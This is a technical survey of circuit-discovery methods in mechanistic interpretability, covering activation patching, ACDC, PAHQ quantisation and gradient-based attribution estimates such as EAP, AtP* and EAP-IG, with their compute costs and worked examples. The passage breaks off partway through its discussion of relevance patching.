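# Efficient search for sparse causal circuits in large language models

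## What a circuit is and what it costs to look for one

A circuit is the small set of parts inside a trained neural network that produces one chosen behaviour. Circuit discovery is the search for those parts, and it belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers usually search by changing something inside the network, running it again, and checking whether the output changes. Each test requires another run, and a large model has a very large number of places to intervene, so much of the work on search methods tries to find the right places with fewer runs.

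### A transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Two kinds of components update the stream, layer by layer. Attention heads carry information from one token position to another, and MLP blocks, each made up of thousands of simple units called neurons, transform the information at a single position. Each head and MLP block reads the stream and adds its output back in. After any given layer, the stream therefore equals the initial representation of the tokens plus the outputs of all the heads and MLP blocks so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

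Because the outputs add up, a head in layer 3 can feed a head in layer 20 directly. Researchers can therefore draw the model as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from one component to a later one that uses its output. The graph is large even for a small model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, that has about 32,000 edges.

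Researchers choose how finely to divide the model. A component can be a whole layer, a head, a neuron, or a learned feature (a direction in the activations that tends to represent one concept). Any of these can be treated as one component across the whole prompt or as a separate component at each token position. A finer division gives researchers more information but takes more computation to test.

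A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for a chosen behaviour. Because this definition depends on what "accounts for" means, Bayat Makou and colleagues use "circuit" as an operational term, to mean a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task under a stated test. A different test may therefore identify a different circuit.

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit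 includes 18% of the model's 144 heads, but each head matters only at particular token positions, so the circuit is much sparser when measured by head-position pairs, of which it includes 1.1%.

### Activation patching on one prompt pair

The basic experiment, activation patching, needs two prompts that differ only in the detail under study. For IOI, the clean prompt can be the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt can be the same sentence with Mary as the giver, which makes "John" the right answer.

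A circuit search also needs a score. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to each possible next token before converting these numbers to probabilities, and the usual score for IOI is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, and the model favoured the right name 99.3% of the time. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score most among the common ones. Components add to the stream, so their effects on the logit difference roughly add up too, whereas the same change in logits can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

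To measure one head:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store the head's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt and record the score.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one and let everything downstream compute as usual.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

The result is the head's effect. If the clean run scores 3.5 and the patched run scores 2.7, the effect is −0.8, and the head was helping the right answer by about that much. Write x for the clean prompt, x′ for the corrupted one, s for the score, and c(x′) for the activation of component c on the corrupted prompt. Then:

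E(c) = s(x | c ← c(x′)) − s(x)

The joint effect of a set S comes from overwriting all its members in the same run:

E(S) = s(x | c ← c(x′) for every c in S) − s(x)

This takes one patched run, whatever the size of S. If effects were additive, E(S) would equal the sum of the individual effects. Several methods that use little compute assume additivity, but the assumption sometimes fails. Researchers can also patch a single edge, which changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves its other outputs unchanged.

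Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define effects in this way, average them over many prompt pairs, and rank components by the absolute value of the average. A component scores low on this measure if it has a real effect on only one prompt, for example because it responds to one particular name. They saw this in a few instances.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can detect. Both IOI prompts are in English, describe a gift, and call for a name next. The prompts are matched so that components handling only these shared features have similar activations in both runs, and patching them has almost no effect. If the corrupted sentence has a third person, Alice, as the giver, neither of the first two names is repeated any more, so patching picks out components that register the repetition in the original prompt. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say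 in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that the matched prompt largely defines the task.

### Breaking a behaviour and restoring it

The steps above start from a working run and damage it, which researchers call noising. A drop in the score means that the model needed the original activation, so noising tests necessity. Denoising tests sufficiency by running the corrupted prompt, inserting one activation from the clean run, and checking whether this restores the right answer.

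Noising and denoising can find different components, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an invented example. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using two components. An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising either component breaks the completion, so noising finds both. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head alone leaves "Peace" corrupted, while the restored neuron's activation already reflects everything computed upstream.

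Denoising works better than noising when components are redundant. If either of two heads can do the job alone, noising one of them changes nothing, because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the behaviour. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves the general case in terms of logic gates. Noising recovers complete AND structures but not complete OR structures, and denoising does the reverse. Most discovery methods rely on noising, so they are most likely to miss components that are redundant.

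### Ranking components and finding a set that works

Patching has two uses that are easy to confuse. One is to rank components by their individual effects, which Heimersheim and Nanda call exploratory patching and which usually means testing components one at a time. The other is to find a set of components that together produce the behaviour. To check such a set, researchers patch everything outside it at once and see whether the behaviour remains.

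The IOI heads show that a ranking by single effects can miss part of a circuit. The three name movers have some of the strongest direct effects on GPT-2 small's answer. Yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three together, replacing their activations with averages from sentences about unrelated names, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name to the output did so instead. A full account of how the model does the task has to include these backup heads, but a ranking by single effects is unlikely to include them.

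For sets, the usual measure is faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues define it as a ratio:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the score when everything outside circuit C is patched, m(∅) is the score when every component is patched, and m(full) is the score of the untouched model. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model's score. Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, the difference in score between the full model and the circuit. The difference was 0.46 out of 3.56, so their circuit kept 87% of the performance. Barez and colleagues estimated that a typical circuit explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

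I would not read too much into a high faithfulness score on its own, for several reasons.

An incomplete circuit can still score well on faithfulness. Wang and colleagues tested a version of their circuit without the backup heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. The difference showed only when they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the model and compared what was left. Even the full circuit did badly when they searched for the most damaging removals, with the gap between circuit and model reaching 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

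Some heads also make the right answer less likely. A circuit that leaves them out can outperform the model it is meant to explain, with a faithfulness above 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore report two measures, one of how well the circuit performs the task and one of how closely it matches the model's behaviour, good or bad.

Faithfulness scores also depend on the test procedure, so figures from two papers are comparable only if they were measured with the same test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers knock out the rest of the model often shift the score significantly. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all the outgoing edges of each selected component, instead of only the edges the search selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

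### Counting the cost

We measure compute in forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from prompt to output. Some methods also need a backward pass, which works back from the output to calculate how sensitive the score is to each activation. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates that a backward pass takes about twice the compute of a forward pass, so we count it as two. Attribution patching, a gradient-based shortcut, uses two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair, which is equivalent to about four forward passes.

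Exact patching requires one patched run for every component on every prompt pair. Each pair also requires two unpatched runs to supply the stored activations and the baseline score, but these add very little compute.

A model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads has 1,024 candidate components (N = 1,024). With 100 prompt pairs, a full sweep takes 1,024 × 100 = 102,400 patched runs. If 8 of these heads matter for some behaviour (k = 8), a researcher who already knew which ones could confirm them on every pair with 8 × 100 = 800 runs. A search method that confirms its findings this way can therefore reduce the number of runs by at most a factor of 128.

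For 1,024 heads a full sweep is affordable on many models. The trouble starts with finer components:

| Components | Number | Patched runs, 1 prompt pair | Patched runs, 100 prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads in the 32-by-32 model | 1,024 | 1,024 | 102,400 |
| The same heads at each of 15 token positions | 15,360 | 15,360 | 1.5 million |
| Edges in GPT-2 small | about 32,000 | about 32,000 | about 3.2 million |
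| Neurons at each of 1,024 token positions in Chinchilla 70B | 2.7 billion | 2.7 billion | 270 billion |

The last row uses a count by Kramár and colleagues for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. At a thousand patched runs per second, sweeping its neurons would take a month for one prompt pair and more than eight years for a hundred. The count grows in proportion to prompt length.

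### False positives and false negatives

Methods that use less compute estimate effects instead of measuring them all, and the estimates can be too high or too low. A false positive is a component that the method marks as important although its true effect is small. A false negative is a component with a large effect that the method misses.

The standard safeguard is to verify the components with the highest estimates by patching each one exactly. Suppose an approximate method shortlists 50 of the 1,024 heads, including seven of the eight that matter. Verifying the list takes 50 × 100 = 5,000 runs. These runs identify the 43 false positives, which the researcher drops. The eighth head is still missing, and the runs give no information about where it is, because they only test heads on the list. Finding it for certain by exact patching could mean measuring the other 974 heads, which would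 take 97,400 more runs and complete the full sweep that the shortlist was meant to avoid. Kramár and colleagues therefore treat false positives as a minor problem and judge methods by how many runs they need to find and verify the components with the largest true effects.

Even the full sweep leaves a backup head off its list if the head's own effect is close to zero. This does not count as a false negative, since the sweep measures that effect correctly, but it means that removing everything on the list may not switch the behaviour off.

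## Exact patching, one component at a time

A full sweep takes more compute than any shortcut, but every effect in its ranking comes from an actual run of the model. Researchers don't have to justify a gradient or regression approximation, and no component drops out because of a bad estimate. Those who design faster methods need these measurements too, because they must know the true effects to count the components a shortcut missed. The runs are also independent, so a lab can spread them over as many processors as it has.

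The measurements are exact only for the chosen prompts, score and replacement activations, and they cover single effects, not joint ones.

### Coarse units in a 70-billion-parameter model

One way to make exact patching feasible on a large model is to use large units. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues did this with Chinchilla 70B in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). They used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options labelled A to D. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the 70B model chose the right letter 68% of the time, while the 7B model did so 26% of the time, which is about chance. They studied how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter, and left aside how it arrives at that answer.

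Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 5,200 components. Patching each one at the final token position on 128 prompt pairs would take 665,600 runs, and the team did not attempt it. They started instead with each component's direct effect, the part of its influence that reaches the output without passing through any later component. Because component outputs add up in the residual stream, the team could compute all 5,200 direct effects from one ordinary forward pass per prompt, provided they treated the model's final rescaling step as fixed. 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect.

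The team ran exact patching on only those 45 components. For each one, they took its activation from a run on one question, inserted it into a run on a question with a different correct answer letter, and measured how far the answer moved towards the first question's letter. With 128 prompt pairs, this took 5,760 runs, less than 1% of the full sweep. Inserting all 45 activations together recovered most of the model's accuracy.

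The heads fell into rough groups. Lieberum and colleagues were most interested in the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the final position to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attended mostly to one fixed letter or spread their attention evenly over all four letters. Some late heads seemed to amplify information that was already present.

Exact patching also showed that the first pass could mislead, because a component's direct effect was only loosely related to its total effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the team had no satisfying explanation. Head 18 in layer 24 had a small direct effect but a very large total one, because it passes information about which option is right to the correct letter heads. Its direct effect was just large enough to place it among the 45 selected components,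 but the first pass would have missed a head that worked only through other heads. To look for such heads, the team patched the edges from earlier components into the correct letter heads and found two more heads that gather information from the text of the right option.

I take this as evidence that exact patching works on a large model once something else has reduced the number of components to test. However, the team could not explain why nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect on questions where B was the right answer. Patching a whole MLP block also doesn't show which of its neurons were responsible for the effect.

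### ACDC step by step

Lieberum and colleagues decided by hand where to look next. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated that step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). ACDC starts with the model's whole graph and tries to delete its edges one by one. A deleted edge carries its corrupted activation from then on.

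1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store all the activations.
2. Put the components in reverse topological order, so that the output comes first and each component comes after everything it feeds into.
3. Take the first component and pick one of the edges entering it. Patch that edge, keep all earlier deletions in place, and run the model on the clean prompts.
4. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the full model. If they have moved away by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
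5. Repeat for the other edges entering that component, then go on to the next component.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the full model G gives token t the probability p(t), and the pruned graph H gives it q(t), then

KL(G‖H) = Σ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)]

with the sum running over all possible next tokens, and the result averaged over the prompts. It is zero when the predictions match and positive otherwise. ACDC deletes an edge e when

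KL(G‖H without e) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The logit difference is a less stable metric than KL divergence, because a pruned graph can score higher than the full model. In an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on the IOI task, its value swung between 1.5 and 5.0 within one run. KL divergence also works without a list of right and wrong answers.

### A six-edge example

Take an invented model with three heads. A and B read the input, C reads A and B, and the output reads B and C. Suppose A and B carry the same information to C, and C needs it from only one of them. With τ = 0.10, ACDC goes through the edges like this:

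| Edge tested | KL before | KL with edge patched | Rise | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C → output | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | keep |
| B → output | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | delete |
| B → C | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 | delete |
| A → C | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.88 | keep |
| input → B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | delete |
| input → A | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.88 | keep |

The circuit is input → A → C → output, with a final KL of 0.05. The fifth test was unnecessary because B no longer fed into anything, and an implementation can skip such edges.

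A sweep of the same six edges would do worse. Patching A → C alone in the intact model raises KL by only 0.03, because B still supplies C. Only C → output has a single effect above 0.10, and a circuit with just that edge has a KL of 0.93, the same as corrupting everything. ACDC avoids this problem because it tests A → C after removing B → C. It does not assume that edge effects add up, and it measures the final circuit's KL directly.

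### The Greater-Than circuit

The result most often associated with ACDC concerns GPT-2 small and prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model tends to complete with a number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had already traced the circuit for this task by hand. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on 100 of these prompts, with τ set to 0.01585 and KL replaced by the task's score, which is the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones.

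ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. All 68 belong to the hand-traced circuit, an impressive lack of false positives, and they include all five of its component types. It is harder to say how many edges ACDC missed. The hand-traced circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction, so ACDC found 26% of them, but the reconstruction links whole groups of components to one another and probably includes edges that do nothing. Conmy and colleagues also warn that circuits found by hand are an unreliable standard. In a more recent test on circuits known by construction, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) found that ACDC ranked edges best under one of two scoring procedures.

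ACDC tests each edge at most once, so its search can take as many patched runs as a full sweep of the edges, about 3.2 million for 100 prompts. Its advantage over the sweep is that it produces a circuit whose edges it has tested together.

An IOI run with 50 prompts on a coarser version of the GPT-2 small graph took 8 minutes on one A100 GPU. Larger experiments that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

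### Why order and threshold matter

ACDC is greedy. It makes the decision that looks best at each edge and never revisits it. Comparing every possible subgraph instead would be manageable for the toy model, which has 2⁶ = 64 subgraphs, but not for a model with 32,000 edges, which has 2³²⁰⁰⁰.

The drawback is that early decisions affect later ones. If ACDC tests A → C before B → C in the toy model, it deletes A → C, because B can still supply the information. It then has to keep B → C and ends with input → B → C → output. This circuit and the one from the opposite order work about equally well but share only one of their three edges. Greedy pruning also discards backup components, because removing their edges has little effect while the main route is intact.

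Heads within a layer are usually visited by index number, because reverse topological order doesn't specify which comes first. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled the heads within each layer of GPT-2 and reran ACDC on IOI at the same threshold. The circuits averaged 353 edges, with 174 edges appearing in every run and 608 in at least one. The circuits still produced the right name about 91% of the time on average, so I think the runs mostly found different workable circuits. An edge's absence from one ACDC circuit is therefore weak evidence that the edge is unimportant.

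The threshold sets the size of the circuit. In the toy model, lowering τ from 0.10 to 0.025 restores two edges, and lowering it to 0.01 keeps all six. Conmy and colleagues saw the same effect in a small four-layer transformer that completes Python documentation. Of the 1,377 edges in its graph, ACDC kept 34 at τ = 0.095, with a KL of 1.2, and 258 at τ = 0.005, with a KL of 0.33. On IOI, ACDC found nine heads at τ = 0.0575, all of them in the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. At a much lower threshold of 0.00398, it also included heads that lower the model's score for the right answer and several undocumented heads. No setting recovered exactly the hand-found circuit.

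The threshold τ limits how much each deletion can raise the KL, but it doesn't limit the circuit's total error, because thousands of small rises can add up. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models, an open family built for research, with thresholds between about 0.00025 and 0.0016. The circuits they used to choose those thresholds had KL values between 0.24 and 0.50, each at least 150 times its threshold. Moving to the next threshold up or down on their grid changed circuit size by a factor of two to three. Anyone using ACDC should therefore report the final KL as well as τ, and preferably repeat the search with other orders.

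Exact measurement also cannot make up for a poor choice of replacement activations. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when deleted edges carried zeros, but did poorly when they carried activations from corrupted inputs. On language tasks, zeros often gave worse results than corrupted activations.

### Why ACDC slows down on larger models

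A larger model requires more runs, and each run takes more compute. *SafeSeek* (2026) notes that the compute ACDC needs grows linearly with the number of edges, which often limits the method to smaller models or selected components. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, because almost every component can feed every later one.

Pythia-160M has 11,467 edges between its heads, MLP blocks, input and output, and Pythia-1.4B has 80,581. Counted the same way, Chinchilla 70B has about 13.4 million. At one test per second, ACDC would need about five months to test all of Chinchilla's edges for a single behaviour.

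Extra hardware speeds up ACDC less than it speeds up a sweep, because each ACDC test depends on which earlier edges survived. Tan and colleagues distinguish an algorithm's total work from its span, the longest sequence of steps that must happen one after another. ACDC's span includes every edge it examines. A lab can process many prompts at once within each test, but it cannot run the tests themselves in parallel without changing the algorithm.

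ACDC is still possible at a billion parameters. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and their full extraction pipeline took about 736 GPU-hours. A funded project can afford that, though they say the compute required limited how many repeat extractions and thresholds they could try.

### Faster runs with PAHQ

If the number of tests is hard to cut, each test can still be made more efficient. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this by storing most of the model's numbers with fewer bits. Computers process 8-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones and need less memory for them, but 8-bit numbers are less precise.

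Rounding everything to 8 bits ruins ACDC's search. Patching one edge often changes the activations only slightly, and rounding erases any change smaller than the gap between neighbouring 8-bit numbers. Small changes also vanish when the model adds them to much larger numbers in the residual stream. ACDC then measures no effect where there was one. On IOI, simple rounding cut ACDC's AUC from 0.98 to 0.53. AUC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen circuit edge above a randomly chosen edge from outside the circuit, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

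PAHQ (Per Attention Head Quantization) uses full precision only where ACDC needs it to test an edge. The head that the edge comes from runs at 32 bits, the other heads at 8, and everything outside attention at 16. ACDC tests edges in a fixed order, so PAHQ can load the next head's 32-bit weights while other calculations are still running. Without this scheduling, a search took 94 minutes, hardly less than with ordinary ACDC.

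On GPT-2 with the IOI task, the full method gave these results:

| | Ordinary ACDC | ACDC with PAHQ |
|---|---|---|
| Search time | 99 min 18 s | 20 min 36 s |
| Memory | 6.23 GB | 4.24 GB |
| AUC, IOI | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| AUC, Greater-Than | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| AUC, Python documentation | 0.95 | 0.89 |

With PAHQ, the search is nearly five times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy on IOI and a larger one on the documentation task. The speedup comes entirely from faster runs, since PAHQ does not reduce the number of tests. In the paper's comparison, the search took about 700 pruning steps instead of 500.

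Wang, Yang and colleagues also applied PAHQ to larger versions of GPT-2, up to GPT-2 XL with 1.5 billion parameters, testing several edges in a batch. They could not run ordinary ACDC on these models for comparison because it required too much computation. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to how much computation ACDC needs. GPT-2 XL has only slightly more parameters than Pythia-1.4B, but it has more layers and more heads per layer, which give it about 765,000 edges by the count used above, more than nine times as many.

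The PAHQ paper does not present the method as a solution for the largest models. Going from Pythia-1.4B to Chinchilla 70B multiplies the number of edges by about 166, and each run also takes more compute. A fivefold speedup offsets only a small part of that increase.

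## Estimating all effects at once with gradients

Each patched run measures only the effect of whatever the researcher patched. A single backward pass computes the score's sensitivity to every component in the model, reusing the results for later layers to compute those for earlier ones. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using these sensitivities to estimate every component's effect. The number of runs then no longer depends on the number of components, which is the strongest argument for the method.

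### From a patched run to a slope

Take one component c on one prompt pair. Its activation is a on the clean prompt and a′ on the corrupted one, so patching changes it by δ = a′ − a. Write s(a) for the score as a function of this activation alone, with everything downstream free to respond. The exact effect is then

E(c) = s(a + δ) − s(a)

A Taylor expansion rewrites s(a + δ) using quantities measured at the clean activation:

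s(a + δ) = s(a) + ∇s(a)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The gradient ∇s(a) lists the slope of the score with respect to each number in the activation, and the Hessian H lists how those slopes change as the activation moves. Attribution patching keeps the gradient term and drops everything after it:

Ê(c) = ∇s(a)·δ

Suppose a head outputs two numbers, which are 1.0 and 0.5 on the clean prompt and 0.2 and 0.9 on the corrupted one. If the slopes are 1.5 and 1.0, the estimate is 1.5 × (−0.8) + 1.0 × 0.4 = −0.8.

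One forward pass on each prompt gives the two activations, and one backward pass from the clean score gives the slopes. Nanda's original version estimates denoising instead, so its backward pass starts from the corrupted run. Each prompt pair takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so 100 pairs take about 400, compared with 102,400 for an exact sweep of 1,024 heads. Patching each head separately at each token position raises the exact sweep to 1.5 million runs, while the gradient estimate stays at 400. For the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 positions, Nanda calculates a 30,000-fold speedup. He calls such comparisons somewhat unfair, because a researcher could first patch each head across all positions and then test individual positions only for the important heads.

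Verification reduces the advantage further, because checking a shortlist of 50 heads adds 5,000 runs. This brings the total to 5,400, and the sweep takes about 19 times as many. Nearly all of the 5,400 runs are for verification, so a more accurate estimate saves compute mainly by shortening the list.

Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and expects it to work for small activations such as head outputs but badly for large ones such as a whole residual stream. Later measurements fit this expectation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared estimated and exact effects for about 2,500 learned features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small and found correlations of at least 0.9996. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.006 for the outputs of whole MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large.

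### Scoring edges

The same three passes can score every edge. Outputs add up in the residual stream, so patching the edge from component u to component v changes v's input by exactly u(x′) − u(x). Multiplying that change by the slope of the score with respect to v's input gives

Ê(u→v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · ∇ᵥs

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, named this edge attribution patching (EAP) and built circuits by keeping the edges with the largest absolute estimates. They compared it with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and the Python documentation task, using hand-traced circuits as the standard. EAP had the higher AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence did on the other.

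EAP cannot use KL divergence as its score. The divergence between the full model and an unpatched copy is zero, its minimum, so all its gradients there are zero and every edge gets an estimate of zero. EAP needs a different score, such as the logit difference.

The individual estimates were much less impressive than the circuits. Syed and colleagues checked them against exact patching on the documentation task rather than on GPT-2 small, where exact patching took too much computation. The R² was 0.27, so a straight line through the points explained 27% of the variation. The line's slope was 0.531, which they took to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope is weak evidence for this. An R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, and two equally spread sets of scores with that correlation would produce a slope of 0.52 even if neither set were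 systematically larger.

The evidence for overestimation is better for a few outlying edges. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved these edges from the clean to the corrupted activation, the score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope overestimated the total change.

A ranking can still identify the most important edges despite errors of this size. Suppose two edges have true effects of 0.9 and 0.6 and all the others are below 0.05. Estimates of 0.5 and 1.4 are badly wrong and reverse the order of the two edges, but both still rank above the rest. On IOI, only six edges outside the hand-traced circuit had estimates beyond ±0.25. Exact tests can then refine the selection. On the documentation task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone. But ACDC cannot restore an edge that EAP has discarded,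 so the most serious errors are near-zero estimates for edges with large effects.

### How a large effect gets a small estimate

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes. The first arises in attention heads. A head compares a query, computed at the current position, with a key at each position it can read from. The softmax function turns these match scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1. When one weight is close to 1, the softmax is saturated, and a small change in that weight's match score barely changes the weight.

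Suppose a token's match score exceeds the other tokens' combined score by 6, which gives it a weight of 0.998. Patching its key lowers this advantage by 8, to −2, and the weight to 0.119. If the model's score rises by 2 for each unit of attention on this token, the true effect is 2 × (0.119 − 0.998) = −1.76. But the weight's slope at the clean value is only 0.0025, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.04. This estimate is more than 40 times too small, so the key would probably be left off the verification list.

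The second cause is cancellation. Suppose patching a head lowers the score by 2.0 through its direct path to the output, while a later head responds to the change and raises the score by 1.8. The true effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is −2.0 + 1.98 = −0.02, a tenth of the true effect.

### The AtP* repairs

AtP*, introduced by Kramár and colleagues, adds a correction for each failure. For queries and keys, it recomputes the softmax with the patched value and multiplies the exact change in the attention weights by the score's slope with respect to those weights. In the example above, this gives the correct answer, 2 × (−0.879) = −1.76. The method still approximates everything after the softmax linearly.

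Recomputing the weights separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. But changing one key leaves the other tokens' weights in the same proportions to one another, and using this fact makes the time proportional to the square instead. Repairing all queries and keys takes less than two forward passes per prompt pair. On Pythia-12B, with a prompt asking for Barcelona's country, this repair accounted for most of the reduction in missed attention components.

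GradDrop addresses cancellation by running one backward pass for each of the model's L layers, blocking the gradient through that layer's output. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because blocking the component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero. If the cancelling head is in layer 1 of a four-layer model and the compensating head is in layer 3, the four estimates are 0, −0.02, −2.0 and −0.02, so GradDrop gives 2.04 / 3 = 0.68. This is more than three times the true size, but it gets the head onto the list, and an exact run will then correct the estimate. In a 24-layer model the same head would get only 0.11, because the average would include more layers that don't affect the cancellation.

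GradDrop adds L backward passes per prompt pair, or (L + 1)/2 if the implementation reuses intermediate results. For the 32-layer model and 100 pairs, this adds the equivalent of 3,300 to 6,400 forward passes to the original 400, comparable to verifying 50 heads.

There is also less evidence for it. Among the neurons where GradDrop corrected the worst misses, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as cancellation would predict. A third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. Cancellation also tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging over many prompt pairs reduces the problem even without a repair. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for a single prompt pair, the softmax repair alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. Neither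 repair rules out false negatives, so the paper also provides a statistical bound on the effects that remain unfound.

### Measuring the slope at several points

If the slope at the clean prompt is misleading, another remedy is to measure it at several points between the two prompts and take the average. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added this idea, known as integrated gradients, to EAP. The resulting method, EAP-IG, blends the two prompts' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's first layer. Step k of m uses the input

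x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

so the last step is the clean prompt itself. The estimate for an edge is

Ê(u→v) = (u(x′) − u(x)) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥs(blend k)

In the saturated-attention example, suppose the match score moves in five equal steps from −2 to 6. The average slope of the weight at those points is 0.097 instead of 0.0025, and the estimate becomes 2 × 0.097 × (−8) = −1.56, close to the true −1.76. The blended inputs also give different predictions from the clean input, so the slopes of the KL divergence are usable again.

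Hanna and colleagues settled on m = 5. For each pair, five forward passes, five backward passes and one more forward pass on the corrupted prompt take about as much compute as 16 forward passes, or 1,600 for 100 pairs.

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, looking for circuits that used 1–2% of the edges and recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. Their faithfulness was higher by about 0.1 on Greater-Than and by at least 0.2 on naming a capital's country. On subject–verb agreement (choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet"), EAP's circuits failed completely until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP block, which the task depends on. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after Hanna and colleagues removed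 components with no path from the input or to the output.

EAP-IG did not help on IOI. With the logit difference as the score, circuits built from exact single-edge effects soon passed a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6.

EAP-IG found better circuits than EAP even though its estimates were not consistently more accurate across all edges. Its total error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with exact patching. But its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, and it found more of the top 50 edges. Most of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges have almost no effect, so an average over all of them mostly measures how well a method orders irrelevant edges.

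EAP-IG also measures something slightly different from single-component patching. It moves every activation at once, so each edge's score includes some of its interactions with the others, as Zhang and Wang point out. Moving one head alone and averaging its slopes would converge on that head's exact effect, but it needs a separate set of passes for each head. They estimate that this would take about 25 GPU-days per task with ten steps on an 8-billion-parameter model.

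### Replacing the slope

RelP (relevance patching) uses the same three passes as attribution patching, but replaces the gradient in the backward pass with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for dividing a network's output among its inputs. Each kind of layer has its own rule, designed mostly to keep the contributions' total the same from one layer to the next.

Many MLP neurons use the activation function GELU, which multiplies the neuron's input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1. At z = −0.75 the neuron's output is −0.17, but the curve is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero. RelP treats the factor Φ(−0.75) = 0.23 as a constant and uses it in place of the gradient. If patching moves z to 0, the output rises by 0.17. The gradient predicts almost no change, while RelP predicts 0.75 × 0.23 = 0.17. If patching moves z to 2, the output rises by 2.12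 and RelP predicts only 0.62, which is still closer than the gradient's estimate of almost zero. In the backward pass, RelP also treats the attention weights and the scaling factor in each normalisation layer as constants.

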